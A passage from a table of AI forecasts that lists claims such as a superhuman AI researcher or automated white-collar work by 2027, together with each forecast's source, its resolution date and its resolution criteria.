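| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Mid-2027 | Data from Anthropic or an outside assessor |
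| A Superhuman AI Researcher exists: probable without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | A leading company would choose AI alone over the best human team without AI |
| The same milestone: under 50% | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | End of 2027 | As above |
| AI can automate all white-collar work: 35 to 65% without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks |
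| High-level machine intelligence is feasible: 10% | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | 2027 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| AI has a 50 percent time horizon of 167 working hours | Kwa and colleagues, March 2025, from the faster trend | Around 2027 | A METR measurement with enough long tasks |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to: 10% | LEAP's experts, 2025 | 2027 | The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which its waiting period almost rules out |
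| **Adoption and effect** | | | |
| Technical workers produce 2.5 times as much value with AI | Workers surveyed by METR, early 2026 | March 2027 | The same question in a new survey |
| AI reduces the workforce at respondents' organisations: 39% expect this | McKinsey's respondents, mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | The share reporting a reduction in McKinsey's next survey |
| People use generative AI in 8% of US working hours (Todd: 12%) | LEAP's experts, 2025 | 2027 | The survey estimates that LEAP uses |
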